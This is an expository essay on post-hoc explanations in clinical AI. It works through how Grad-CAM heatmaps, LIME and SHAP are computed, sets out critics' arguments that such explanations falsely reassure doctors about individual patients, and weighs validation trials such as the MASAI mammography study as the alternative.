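# Post-hoc explanations and false reassurance in clinical care

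## What a post-hoc explanation is and how a heatmap is made

Many medical AI systems show an explanation next to their output. For example, software that analyses a chest radiograph might display the word "pneumonia" with a probability, beside a second copy of the radiograph with a patch of red and yellow over the lower part of one lung. The coloured overlay is called a heatmap, or saliency map, and it marks the regions that an explanation method scores as most influential on the output. It is meant to help the clinician see what the output is based on and judge how far to rely on it. Physicians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it can do that for an individual patient, and about whether it instead reassures people who should be checking the output.

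*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind, a 121-layer neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs. The network outputs the probability of pneumonia, and the researchers drew a heatmap from its last layers. One example shows a patient with pneumonia in several places. In the caption, a practising radiologist wrote that the model detected airspace disease in the left lower and right upper lobes and so arrived at the diagnosis. The heatmap contains only colours at positions, and the radiologist supplied the term "airspace disease". In doing so, the radiologist filled what critics call the interpretability gap between seeing which region mattered and knowing what in that region mattered.

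### The vocabulary of the dispute

CheXNet is a black-box model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) uses the term for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. CheXNet would still be a black box if every number inside it were published, because there are millions of them and no single one means anything to a reader. An interpretable model uses a calculation simple enough for a person to follow, so it needs no second procedure to explain it. Examples include a short decision tree and a sum of points for age, blood pressure and a few other items. Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability can cover every field, but interpretable models usually have a deliberate limit on their form, such as a cap on the number of variables.

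A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate procedure after the model has run. Turning off a heatmap, for example, does not change the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. Writers differ over what the separate procedure is. Rudin describes it as a second model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) takes the opposite side from Rudin and describes it as an approximation built from the black box's record of inputs and outputs. Both descriptions fit LIME and, for the most part, SHAP, two methods explained below. They fit CheXNet's heatmap badly, because that procedure reads numbers from inside the network instead of imitating its behaviour. The complaint that post-hoc explanations are "mere approximations" therefore does not apply to every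 method in the same way.

Explanations also differ in scope. A heatmap is a local explanation, which concerns one output, such as "pneumonia" for a particular patient. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all cases. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how the average output changes as one input goes up or down.

The most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to a human expert. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a pneumonia heatmap, which is plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist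 would expect to see signs of the disease. Anyone with a radiologist's outline of the disease can measure plausibility by computing how much the heatmap overlaps it, but that overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a heatmap can land on a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it. And if a network has learned to recognise a marker on the film rather than the disease, a faithful heatmap will highlight the marker and look absurd to a radiologist.

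Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a program explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the program than without it, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors. Yet the highlights would be unrelated to the classifier's reasoning. So a trial in which doctors perform better with heatmaps would be good evidence that the heatmaps help but no evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information, and they ask for tests that measure how faithful an explanation is.

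The argument also involves two human biases. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, as when a tired doctor accepts "pneumonia" because the software produced it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to take ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes, as when a doctor who already suspected pneumonia counts the red patch as a second opinion without asking what else could have coloured that spot. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that users more readily believe explanations that agree with them.

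### From feature maps to a heatmap

CheXNet's heatmap is a class activation map, a technique that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for ordinary photographs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other network designs, and Grad-CAM is now one of the most widely used heatmap methods in medical imaging. For a network built like CheXNet, the two methods produce the same heatmap, and a reader with patience can do the arithmetic by hand.

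A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, layer after layer, and each filter responds to some visual pattern. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, or channels. Each number in a channel records how strongly its pattern appeared in one part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same 121-layer design as CheXNet on radiographs of 320 by 320 pixels. Their network ends with 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of about 32 by 32 pixels.

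Write $A_k(u,v)$ for the number in channel $k$ at row $u$ and column $v$, and let each channel have $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The network turns this stack into a score in two steps. First it averages each channel over all its cells, an operation called global average pooling:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

Then a linear layer multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_k$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

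$$z = \sum_k w_k a_k + b$$

The result $z$ is the class score for pneumonia, and a fixed S-shaped function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A channel with a positive weight counts towards pneumonia, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The averaging discards position, so at this last stage the same numbers arranged differently over the grid would give the same score.

The heatmap puts position back. It applies the same weights to the channels before the averaging:

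$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

Grad-CAM computes this map less directly, in a way that also works on other networks. It computes the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which $z$ would change if a given number in a channel rose slightly, and averages that gradient over the cells of each channel to get the channel's weight. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $w_k/(HW)$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum is $M$ divided by $HW$. The division doesn't change the picture, because the software rescales the map. Chapagai and colleagues ran both calculations on eight radiographs. After they multiplied the Grad-CAM maps by $HW$, the two sets of maps agreed to within 0.00002, against a peak value of 31.25.

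To prepare the map for display, the software sets the negative values to zero, scales the rest to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the small grid to the size of the radiograph and adds colour. The network supplied only one number per grid cell, so the soft, rounded edges of the patch come from the enlargement.

Before the negatives disappear, the map has an exact relation to the score. Adding up all its cells gives

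$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v) = HW\sum_k w_k a_k = HW(z-b)$$

Zhou and colleagues used a simpler form of the relation. They summed each channel, where others average it, and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score. Chapagai and colleagues apply the relation to the clinic, arguing that the map spatially rearranges evidence the score already summarises and is not an independent measurement. A doctor who sees a high probability and then a glowing patch therefore does not have two independent findings that agree. The map does add the location of the evidence.

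For example, a toy network might have two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid of cells. Channel 1 has a 4 in the top-left cell, channel 2 has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, and every other cell is zero. The channels' weights are 1 and −1, so channel 2 counts against the diagnosis.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Full map $M$ | Map after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
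| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score minus its bias is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the four cells gives 2, the sum of the full map. Zeroing the negative values removes all the evidence against the diagnosis and raises the sum to 4, which no longer matches the score.

If the 2 in channel 2 grows to a 6, the score minus its bias falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With a bias of zero, the probability of the disease drops from 62 to 38 per cent, but the displayed heatmap still shows the same hot cell in the top left. Rescaling also hides the strength of the evidence, since replacing the 4 with a 40 would still give one cell at full brightness. The heatmap has to be read alongside the probability, and even then it leaves out the evidence against the disease.

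Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they worked with photographs that might contain both a cat and a dog, where negative values for "cat" probably belong to the dog. They also found that maps without this step located objects less accurately. Their reasoning applies poorly to a yes-or-no question about one disease, where the negative values may be the signs that the patient is healthy, which a doctor would want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues also conceded that a coarse patch over the cat doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

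Grad-CAM accounts exactly for the score in only one family of networks. Many other networks give every cell of every channel its own weight, and Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM's averaging can then go wrong. Suppose a two-by-two channel has a 4 in the top left and a 2 in the bottom right, and the network weights those cells by 1 and −1 and the other two by zero. The cells contribute 4 and −2 to the score, but the four weights average to zero, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by zero and produces a blank heatmap. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which here is its weight, and recovers the 4 and the −2. Experiments are needed to determine how faithful heatmaps are on real medical networks.

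### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is designed to explain any classifier by observing how its output responds to changes in the input, without access to the inside of the model. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches were present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original image. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. For tables and text, the software varies features or words instead of patches. The paper gives the example of a patient for whom a model predicts flu,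 where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model has to match the original model only for inputs similar to this patient's, but if the original model behaves erratically even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because the whole image is sepia-toned, no selection of patches will reveal that.

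SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the patient's features as the players and the output as the payout. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output when it knows nothing about the patient. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, so SHAP takes the average over every possible order. For a model with $n$ features, where $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

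$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model uses a patient's age and blood oxygen to estimate her risk of a complication after surgery. The average risk is 10 per cent. Knowing only that she is 82 raises the estimate to 20 per cent, knowing only that her oxygen is low raises it to 30, and knowing both raises it to 60.

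| Order in which the features are revealed | Contribution of age | Contribution of low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then oxygen | +10 points | +40 points |
| Oxygen, then age | +30 points | +20 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +20 points | +30 points |

The base value and the two shares add up to the output: 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the output has this property while also giving nothing to absent features and never lowering a feature's share when its influence on the model grows. Age alone adds 10 points and low oxygen alone adds 20, so the remaining 20 points arise only from the combination. SHAP splits those 20 points evenly between the two features, so a bar chart of the shares doesn't show that the danger lies in being old and short of oxygen at once. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature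 doubles the number of sets, and 20 features already make over a million. Practical versions use a sample instead, and they often assume that features vary independently, which clinical measurements seldom do.

In a SHAP chart for tabular data, the features at least have names. Cinà and colleagues stress that a single pixel means nothing by itself, but a clinician who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a model's output can ask whether that makes medical sense.

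### Why medicine wanted explanations

Much of the demand for explanations came from distrust. Ribeiro and colleagues began from the premise that people who do not trust a model will not use it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen that may support this. The trial tested software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. The software missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers did and recognised them faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The alerts gave no reasons, which Hildt thinks could have played an essential part. But nobody studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts, and she allows that poor training and frequent false alarms may also explain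 it. Demand also came from professional bodies. Lago and colleagues cite an American College of Radiology workshop, which concluded that clinical use of AI would stay limited until developers dealt more fully with safety, effectiveness, reliability and transparency.

Another fear was that a model might be right for bad reasons. Accuracy on held-back test data cannot rule this out, because the test data may share the flaws of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it could score well and still be useless on new patients. Nobody would notice this from the predictions alone, but a list of influential factors with "patient ID" at the top would expose it. Draelos and Carin cite a similar failure in radiology, where a network predicted pneumonia from metal tokens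 in the image. Clinicians who cannot follow how a system reached its output may also be unable to tell that it treats patients of one race or sex worse than others.

The remaining reason concerns what doctors owe their patients. Informed consent requires that patients understand their options, and a doctor who can say only that the computer recommended surgery can give them little reason for it. Hildt lists patient autonomy and the doctor-patient relationship among ethicists' reasons for wanting explainability. Hatherley and colleagues describe two related difficulties for doctors. On one view, a doctor who cannot understand how a system reached its recommendation is not justified in accepting it. And when the doctor and the system disagree, say over whether a shadow on the radiograph is pneumonia or an old scar, a bare probability gives the doctor no reasoning to dispute.

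## The critics' case that a heatmap cannot justify a decision about one patient

Critics argue that a heatmap gives the doctor no reasoning to dispute. Most of their case comes from three texts. In the first, Rudin argued against explaining black boxes in any high-stakes field. In the second, *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that a near-consensus in favour of explainable AI overstated the benefits of explanations and understated their drawbacks. The third is *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) summarises the critics' view that post-hoc explanations are useful for developing fair and reliable systems, but that clinicians should not use them to justify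 acting on an individual output. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on validation instead, and Rudin on interpretable models.

Suppose the software gives a man an 85 per cent probability of pneumonia and colours a patch over his lower left lung. His doctor thinks the patch is in the right place and, partly for that reason, prescribes antibiotics. No critic sets out the whole case against her in one list, but together their papers and some later ones yield this argument:

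1. A heatmap justifies a decision about a patient only if it gives the doctor good reason to believe the output for that patient, or to expect the treatment to work.
2. A heatmap marks where the influential region lies and leaves open what in that region mattered. The doctor fills the blank, usually with whatever she would have looked for herself.
3. A procedure separate from the model produces the heatmap, so the reasons it suggests may not be the model's reasons, and the doctor cannot tell whether they are.
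4. Even a correct account of how the model reached "pneumonia" does not show that the patient has pneumonia.
5. The features that raise the model's output go along with the disease in the training data and need not cause it, so they cannot show which treatment will help.
6. Therefore a heatmap cannot justify a decision about one patient.

Premises 2 to 5 are separate objections, and a defender who answers one of them still has to answer the rest.

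### What the patch leaves open

The lower left part of a chest radiograph shows lung tissue, ribs, the edge of the heart and the top of the diaphragm, and in a hospital patient often a wire or a tube. A red patch there covers several of these. The network may have responded to consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid and looks white), to the wire, or to some texture that radiologists have no name for. Holm describes the result as a blank that the clinician has to fill. Because of confirmation bias, the clinician will very likely assume that the model responded to consolidation, as she would have. In their 2025 defence of explainable AI, Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues reject individual explanations because users often cannot decide whether an explanation is sensible for the case in front of them, and fall back on unwarranted intuition.

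Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, describe the same mistake in an example involving the liver. A clinician uses a model that diagnoses metabolic disorders from images, and the explanations highlight fat in the liver. Because fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, she concludes that the model has learned to detect it, and she may trust the model more. Babic and colleagues warn of a related habit, the narrative fallacy, in which users recast explanations into a misleading story. A clinician could do this with a cough, a fever and a red patch on a heatmap.

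Rudin adds that a map can be too vague to distinguish one answer from another. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Similarly, a patch that fits pneumonia and a collapsed lung equally well gives the doctor no reason to prefer pneumonia. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem from readers. Medical papers sometimes select their examples in a similar way. The clinicians who assessed *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest radiographs, reviewed 100 heatmaps, all from images that the model had classified correctly, and judged that 95 per cent matched the expected region at least partly. Without maps from misclassified images, readers cannot tell whether a well-placed patch indicates a correct output.

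But the gap is wider in some heatmaps than in others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, acknowledges the gap but gives the example of a horse classifier that focuses on a copyright watermark, where the error is immediately obvious. The equivalent on a chest X-ray is a highlighted patch over the marker that identifies a portable machine. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* cites a review in which many covid-19 detection models relied on erroneous features, including this marker. Portable X-rays generally come from sicker patients, so the marker helps to predict a bad outcome.

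When a heatmap highlights the corner of a film, the location is nearly enough to identify the feature the model used, because the corner contains little besides the marker. A highlighted area inside the lung is very little help in identifying that feature. The interpretability gap therefore weakens a reassuring heatmap much more than an alarming one. The electrocardiogram article similarly concludes that saliency maps are better suited to finding a model's wrong focus than to explaining its output.

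Researchers can also learn more about what a model relies on by testing a guess on many images. Cinà and colleagues (2023) propose writing the guess as a rule. For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, the rule might be that whenever an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80 per cent of the explanation's weight falls on the crossing. Software then measures how well the explanations fit the rule. For pneumonia, the researchers would need a large set of radiographs on which radiologists had outlined the consolidation. If the heat followed the outlines wherever the consolidation lay, the model would be unlikely to be relying on the wire or the edge of the heart. A doctor with one radiograph and a patient waiting cannot run this test.

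### Reasons that may not be the model's

Even if the explanation named consolidation, the doctor would still need to know that the model had used it. Babic and colleagues object that a second algorithm fitted to the black box's outputs produces rationales that are not necessarily the actual reasons for those outputs. They call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" because the user gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better.

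The critics warn that, in practice, changing a few pixels might produce a very different explanation, and a doctor who saw this would naturally question the tool. They also argue that if the model missed a pneumonia and the hospital investigated, a second algorithm's explanation could obscure the source of the mistake. The investigation becomes harder still when a system has several black-box components, each with its own partial explanation.

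Rudin goes further and argues that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. The model would then have been interpretable from the start. So no explanation of a true black box is completely faithful, and any of them may misrepresent the model for some patients. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. It is wrong for one patient in ten, and since the doctor doesn't know which patients those are, she can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

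The argument establishes less than Rudin claims, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. CheXNet's full map accounts exactly for the score, yet it could not replace the network, because it depends on channels that the earlier layers compute. Rudin's argument shows only that every explanation of a black box is incomplete. Researchers have to test each method separately to learn whether it also misleads. Incompleteness alone can do harm, as when the displayed heatmap leaves out the evidence against pneumonia.

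The 90 per cent example is also too strict. Doctors rely on many tests that err more than one time in ten, because somebody has measured those errors against a reference standard. But explanations, as Cinà and colleagues concede, have no obvious ground truth to compare them with. So the problem is that the doctor doesn't know the heatmap's error rate, which might be much higher or much lower than one in ten.

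Rudin's better evidence comes from criminal justice. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. ProPublica's model could therefore approximate the scores without using the same information. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

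The same thing could happen with chest radiographs. If patients who need a portable machine also tend to have whiter lungs, an explanation based only on white lung could closely match the outputs of a model that relies on the marker. This risk is greater for LIME and other methods that approximate the model from its inputs and outputs than for Grad-CAM.

Hildt describes a study in which three networks sorted patients by stage of dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82 per cent. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly. A doctor looking at the marked regions could not tell which.

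Holm suggests that a simplified account of a black box might help explain it, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand how gases behave even though it is not strictly true of any real gas. The comparison is fair, but physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, while the doctor doesn't know when her heatmap does. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it premature to assume that they never will.

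### A faithful account of a wrong output

Hatherley and colleagues (2025) credit Ghassemi and colleagues with the point that explaining how a model arrived at an output does not show that anyone ought to accept the output as true. Suppose a heatmap faithfully shows that the model responded to a patchy white area in the lower left lung. Pneumonia can cause that appearance, but so can many other things, as the essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* notes. If the patient has one of those instead, the heatmap will still faithfully highlight the same area.

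Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) distinguish explanation from justification in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. An explanation describes why a reasoner reached a judgment, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the judgment is good. In their example, a model classifies a patient as high risk from a breast scan, and the software highlights the features that most influenced the model. Even if those features look relevant, the physician has little reason to accept the output, particularly if she disagrees with it.

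Developers can easily overlook the difference between locating a known infection and determining whether one is present. *HybridCATNet*, a paper on a pneumonia detector, compares heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on 300 radiographs. In 92.7 per cent of cases the heatmap overlapped the outlined infection with more than 70 per cent coverage, and the paper reports that clinicians found the maps interpretable enough to justify clinical assessment. But radiologists had already marked the infection on those radiographs, while a doctor with a new patient does not yet know whether there is any.

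The objection applies to explanations in general, not just post-hoc ones, as Hatherley and colleagues say in their 2025 paper. A small decision tree might output "pneumonia" because the patient has a fever, a cough and low blood oxygen. The tree's reasoning is fully visible, but the patient may still have a blood clot in the lung. The objection therefore gives Rudin no reason to prefer an interpretable model to a black box with a heatmap. Her preference has to rest on the interpretability gap and on faithfulness, where the tree does have the advantage.

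An explanation that cannot prove an output true may still help the doctor decide whether to believe it. Heat over the portable marker would give her a good reason to discount the output. Heat over the lung might prompt her to check the radiograph again. If she then saw consolidation, that would justify her diagnosis, and the heatmap would only have shown her where to look. Well-placed patches may also accompany correct outputs more often than badly placed ones do. A heatmap would then be evidence in the way that a blood test is, whatever the model's reasoning, much like the highlighted punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The critics cannot rule this out by logic alone, so they need experiments to support their conclusion.

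### Correlates and causes

The causal objection comes mostly from later writers. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish why a system denied a borrower credit from why she is not creditworthy. The same distinction applies to the patient with the red patch. The model may have produced "pneumonia" because of a white area in his lung, but he is ill because of a microbe, and antibiotics will help only if the microbe is a bacterium. The heatmap does not identify the microbe. If the model relied on the portable marker, taking his next radiograph on a fixed machine would lower the output without making him any better.

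Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation to show how far a model's features can differ from the causes of a disease. They invented a population in which they knew every cause of kidney disease, and trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose it from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model performed well on 100,000 new cases, ranking a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 80 per cent of the time and giving well-calibrated probabilities. But its SHAP explanations would mislead anyone who read them as medical advice.

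| Feature | Role in the simulated population | SHAP result | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | A treatment for diabetes, which causes kidney disease; no effect of its own | Most influential; raises the predicted risk | Stopping the insulin |
| Smoking | Causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease | Least influential | Thinking that smoking is harmless |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk | Thinking that age protects, or that the model is broken |

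SHAP described all three patterns correctly. Insulin ranked first because the model had no data on diabetes, and an insulin prescription indicated that a patient had it. Smoking ranked last because blood pressure already provided most of the predictive information that smoking could add. The result for age arose because the data included only hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease each bring people to hospital, so a young patient is more likely than an old one to be there because of kidney disease.

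This is the weakest of the four objections to the pneumonia heatmap. Doctors routinely diagnose from effects. Consolidation, like fever, is an effect of the infection, and a reliable effect is enough for a diagnosis. The case for antibiotics then comes from what medicine knows about bacterial pneumonia, not from the heatmap. The objection is much stronger against models that predict a risk the doctor hopes to lower. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, make a similar distinction. They argue that a list of influential features may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires explaining the mechanisms or what would happen otherwise. Carriero and colleagues also stress that the problem remains in models that are transparent by design, because those learn correlations too.

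### When the features have names

The main reply to the critics is based on the difference between pixels and named features such as glucose. Cinà and colleagues (2025) accept the interpretability gap for images, since nobody can be sure that the model recognises a kidney where the doctor sees one. They argue that the criticism is much weaker for health records, whose entries already have a plain meaning.

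Suppose the hospital replaces the pneumonia heatmap with a SHAP chart based on the patient's record. The chart lists temperature, blood oxygen and white cell count, and the doctor doesn't have to guess what "blood oxygen" means. She might also notice that the model treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless, and discount the output. Cinà and colleagues give this as an example of how an explanation can be useful for one patient, as one piece of information among several. This answers the interpretability gap well, as the critics describe it.

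Some of the gap remains, though, because models combine features. The 2023 paper by Cinà and colleagues contains an artificial dataset in which the outcome depends on

$$x_1x_3-(1-x_3)x_1+x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any value and $x_3$ is either 0 or 1. When $x_3$ is 1, the expression reduces to $x_1+x_2$, and when $x_3$ is 0 it becomes $-x_1+x_2$. The same high value of $x_1$ therefore counts towards the outcome in one case and against it in another. A chart for a single case would give $x_1$ a positive or a negative share, but would not show that $x_3$ had decided the sign. If $x_1$ were glucose and $x_3$ a diagnosis of diabetes, the doctor would have to guess at the connection, and confirmation bias could enter again.

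Naming the features in an explanation does not make it faithful to the model. Age, race and criminal history have plain meanings, yet by Rudin's account ProPublica still drew the wrong conclusion about COMPAS. Charts of important features can also be unstable. Martens and colleagues mention that approximate SHAP can return different sets of important features when it is run twice on the same model and data with different random seeds. Named features don't make the model's output correct either. A doctor who learns that the model output "pneumonia" because of low oxygen still has to ask what else lowers oxygen.

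Named features make it easier to mistake an explanation for a claim about causes. Seeing "insulin" at the top of a chart might tempt a clinician to change a prescription, whereas a red patch over a lung would not. The simulation by Carriero and colleagues also counts against the idea that a clinician can check whether an output is sensible. A doctor who saw that old age lowered the predicted risk of kidney disease would probably reject the model, even though the pattern was real among hospital patients and the model predicted well. Cinà and colleagues agree in the 2025 paper that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. Their reply therefore answers most of the first objection but not the other three.

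### Many patients and one

The critics do accept explanations as a tool for studying a model. Babic and colleagues think ersatz understanding may not matter when researchers use many approximations of a black box to generate testable hypotheses or to improve the system. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues also hold that explanations can be useful in the general case but not in the individual one.

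A developer might go through the heatmaps of 1,000 radiographs and find heat over the portable marker in 200 of them. She doesn't have to believe the heatmaps, because she can cover the marker, run the model again and see whether the scores fall. If they don't, she has wasted only an afternoon. A few unfaithful maps do her little harm, since she is looking for a pattern across many images. A doctor can't experiment like this before she treats her patient, and he may be harmed if she misreads the heatmap.

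Examining 1,000 radiographs would not be enough without the follow-up test. A method that highlights edges regardless of what the model has learned will highlight them in every image, and this consistency could make an artefact look like a real finding.

The two uses also overlap more than the critics suggest. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinicians who check individual explanations may notice and report problems, which helps those who monitor the model as a whole. Evidence about the whole model could also help a doctor interpret a single heatmap. Suppose the developer had shown that, for this model, heat in the lower lung nearly always followed consolidation, and that outputs with such a patch were right more often than other outputs with the same probability. The doctor could then give some weight to a single heatmap, as she does to a blood test whose chemistry she has never studied.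 Ghassemi and colleagues object to users who judge an explanation by intuition, but this doctor would be using measured error rates. Somebody would have to collect those rates for each model, and until then the critics are right that a well-placed patch should not make her more confident in the diagnosis.

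## The critics' alternatives to explanation

A doctor who ignores the heatmap still has to decide what to do with the 85 per cent probability of pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues would let her act on it if trials had shown that the system works. Rudin would replace the system with one whose calculation the doctor can follow, which would make the heatmap unnecessary.

### Trials in place of explanations

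Holm names the two sides of the dispute over trials. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the device has met medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she receives a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output. Only the Validation View permits the use of a black box that has done well in trials but comes without explanations. Supporters of the Explanation View can demand trials as well, because their view makes explanations necessary but not sufficient.

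The main argument for the Validation View is an analogy with drugs. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues (2023) report that other writers give penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy as further examples.

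Medicine can establish that a treatment works without knowing its mechanism, by running a randomised trial. Researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or a comparison group, so the groups resemble each other on average in age, severity of disease and everything else that might affect the result, including things nobody measured. If the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the treatment. Evidence-based medicine therefore ranks such trials above other single studies and puts expert opinion at the bottom. It treats laboratory knowledge of mechanisms as only indirect evidence that a treatment works. By the same standard, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would be weak evidence that software benefits patients, because it describes only how the software works.

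In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes this as a consistency argument, meaning that medicine should judge software by the rules it already applies to other interventions. London adds that demanding explanations could lead to deaths if the systems that doctors can understand are less accurate. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for that risk. The public may tend to agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study with citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

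Holm reports that Ghassemi and colleagues want tests on as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. A developer's own accuracy figures would not be enough for them. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a 2021 investigation of the Epic sepsis model, a proprietary warning system, which found that it performed worse than the company claimed. The model also relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test, so a warning could add little to what they already thought.

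### What a mammography trial can establish

Trials of the kind the critics want now exist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

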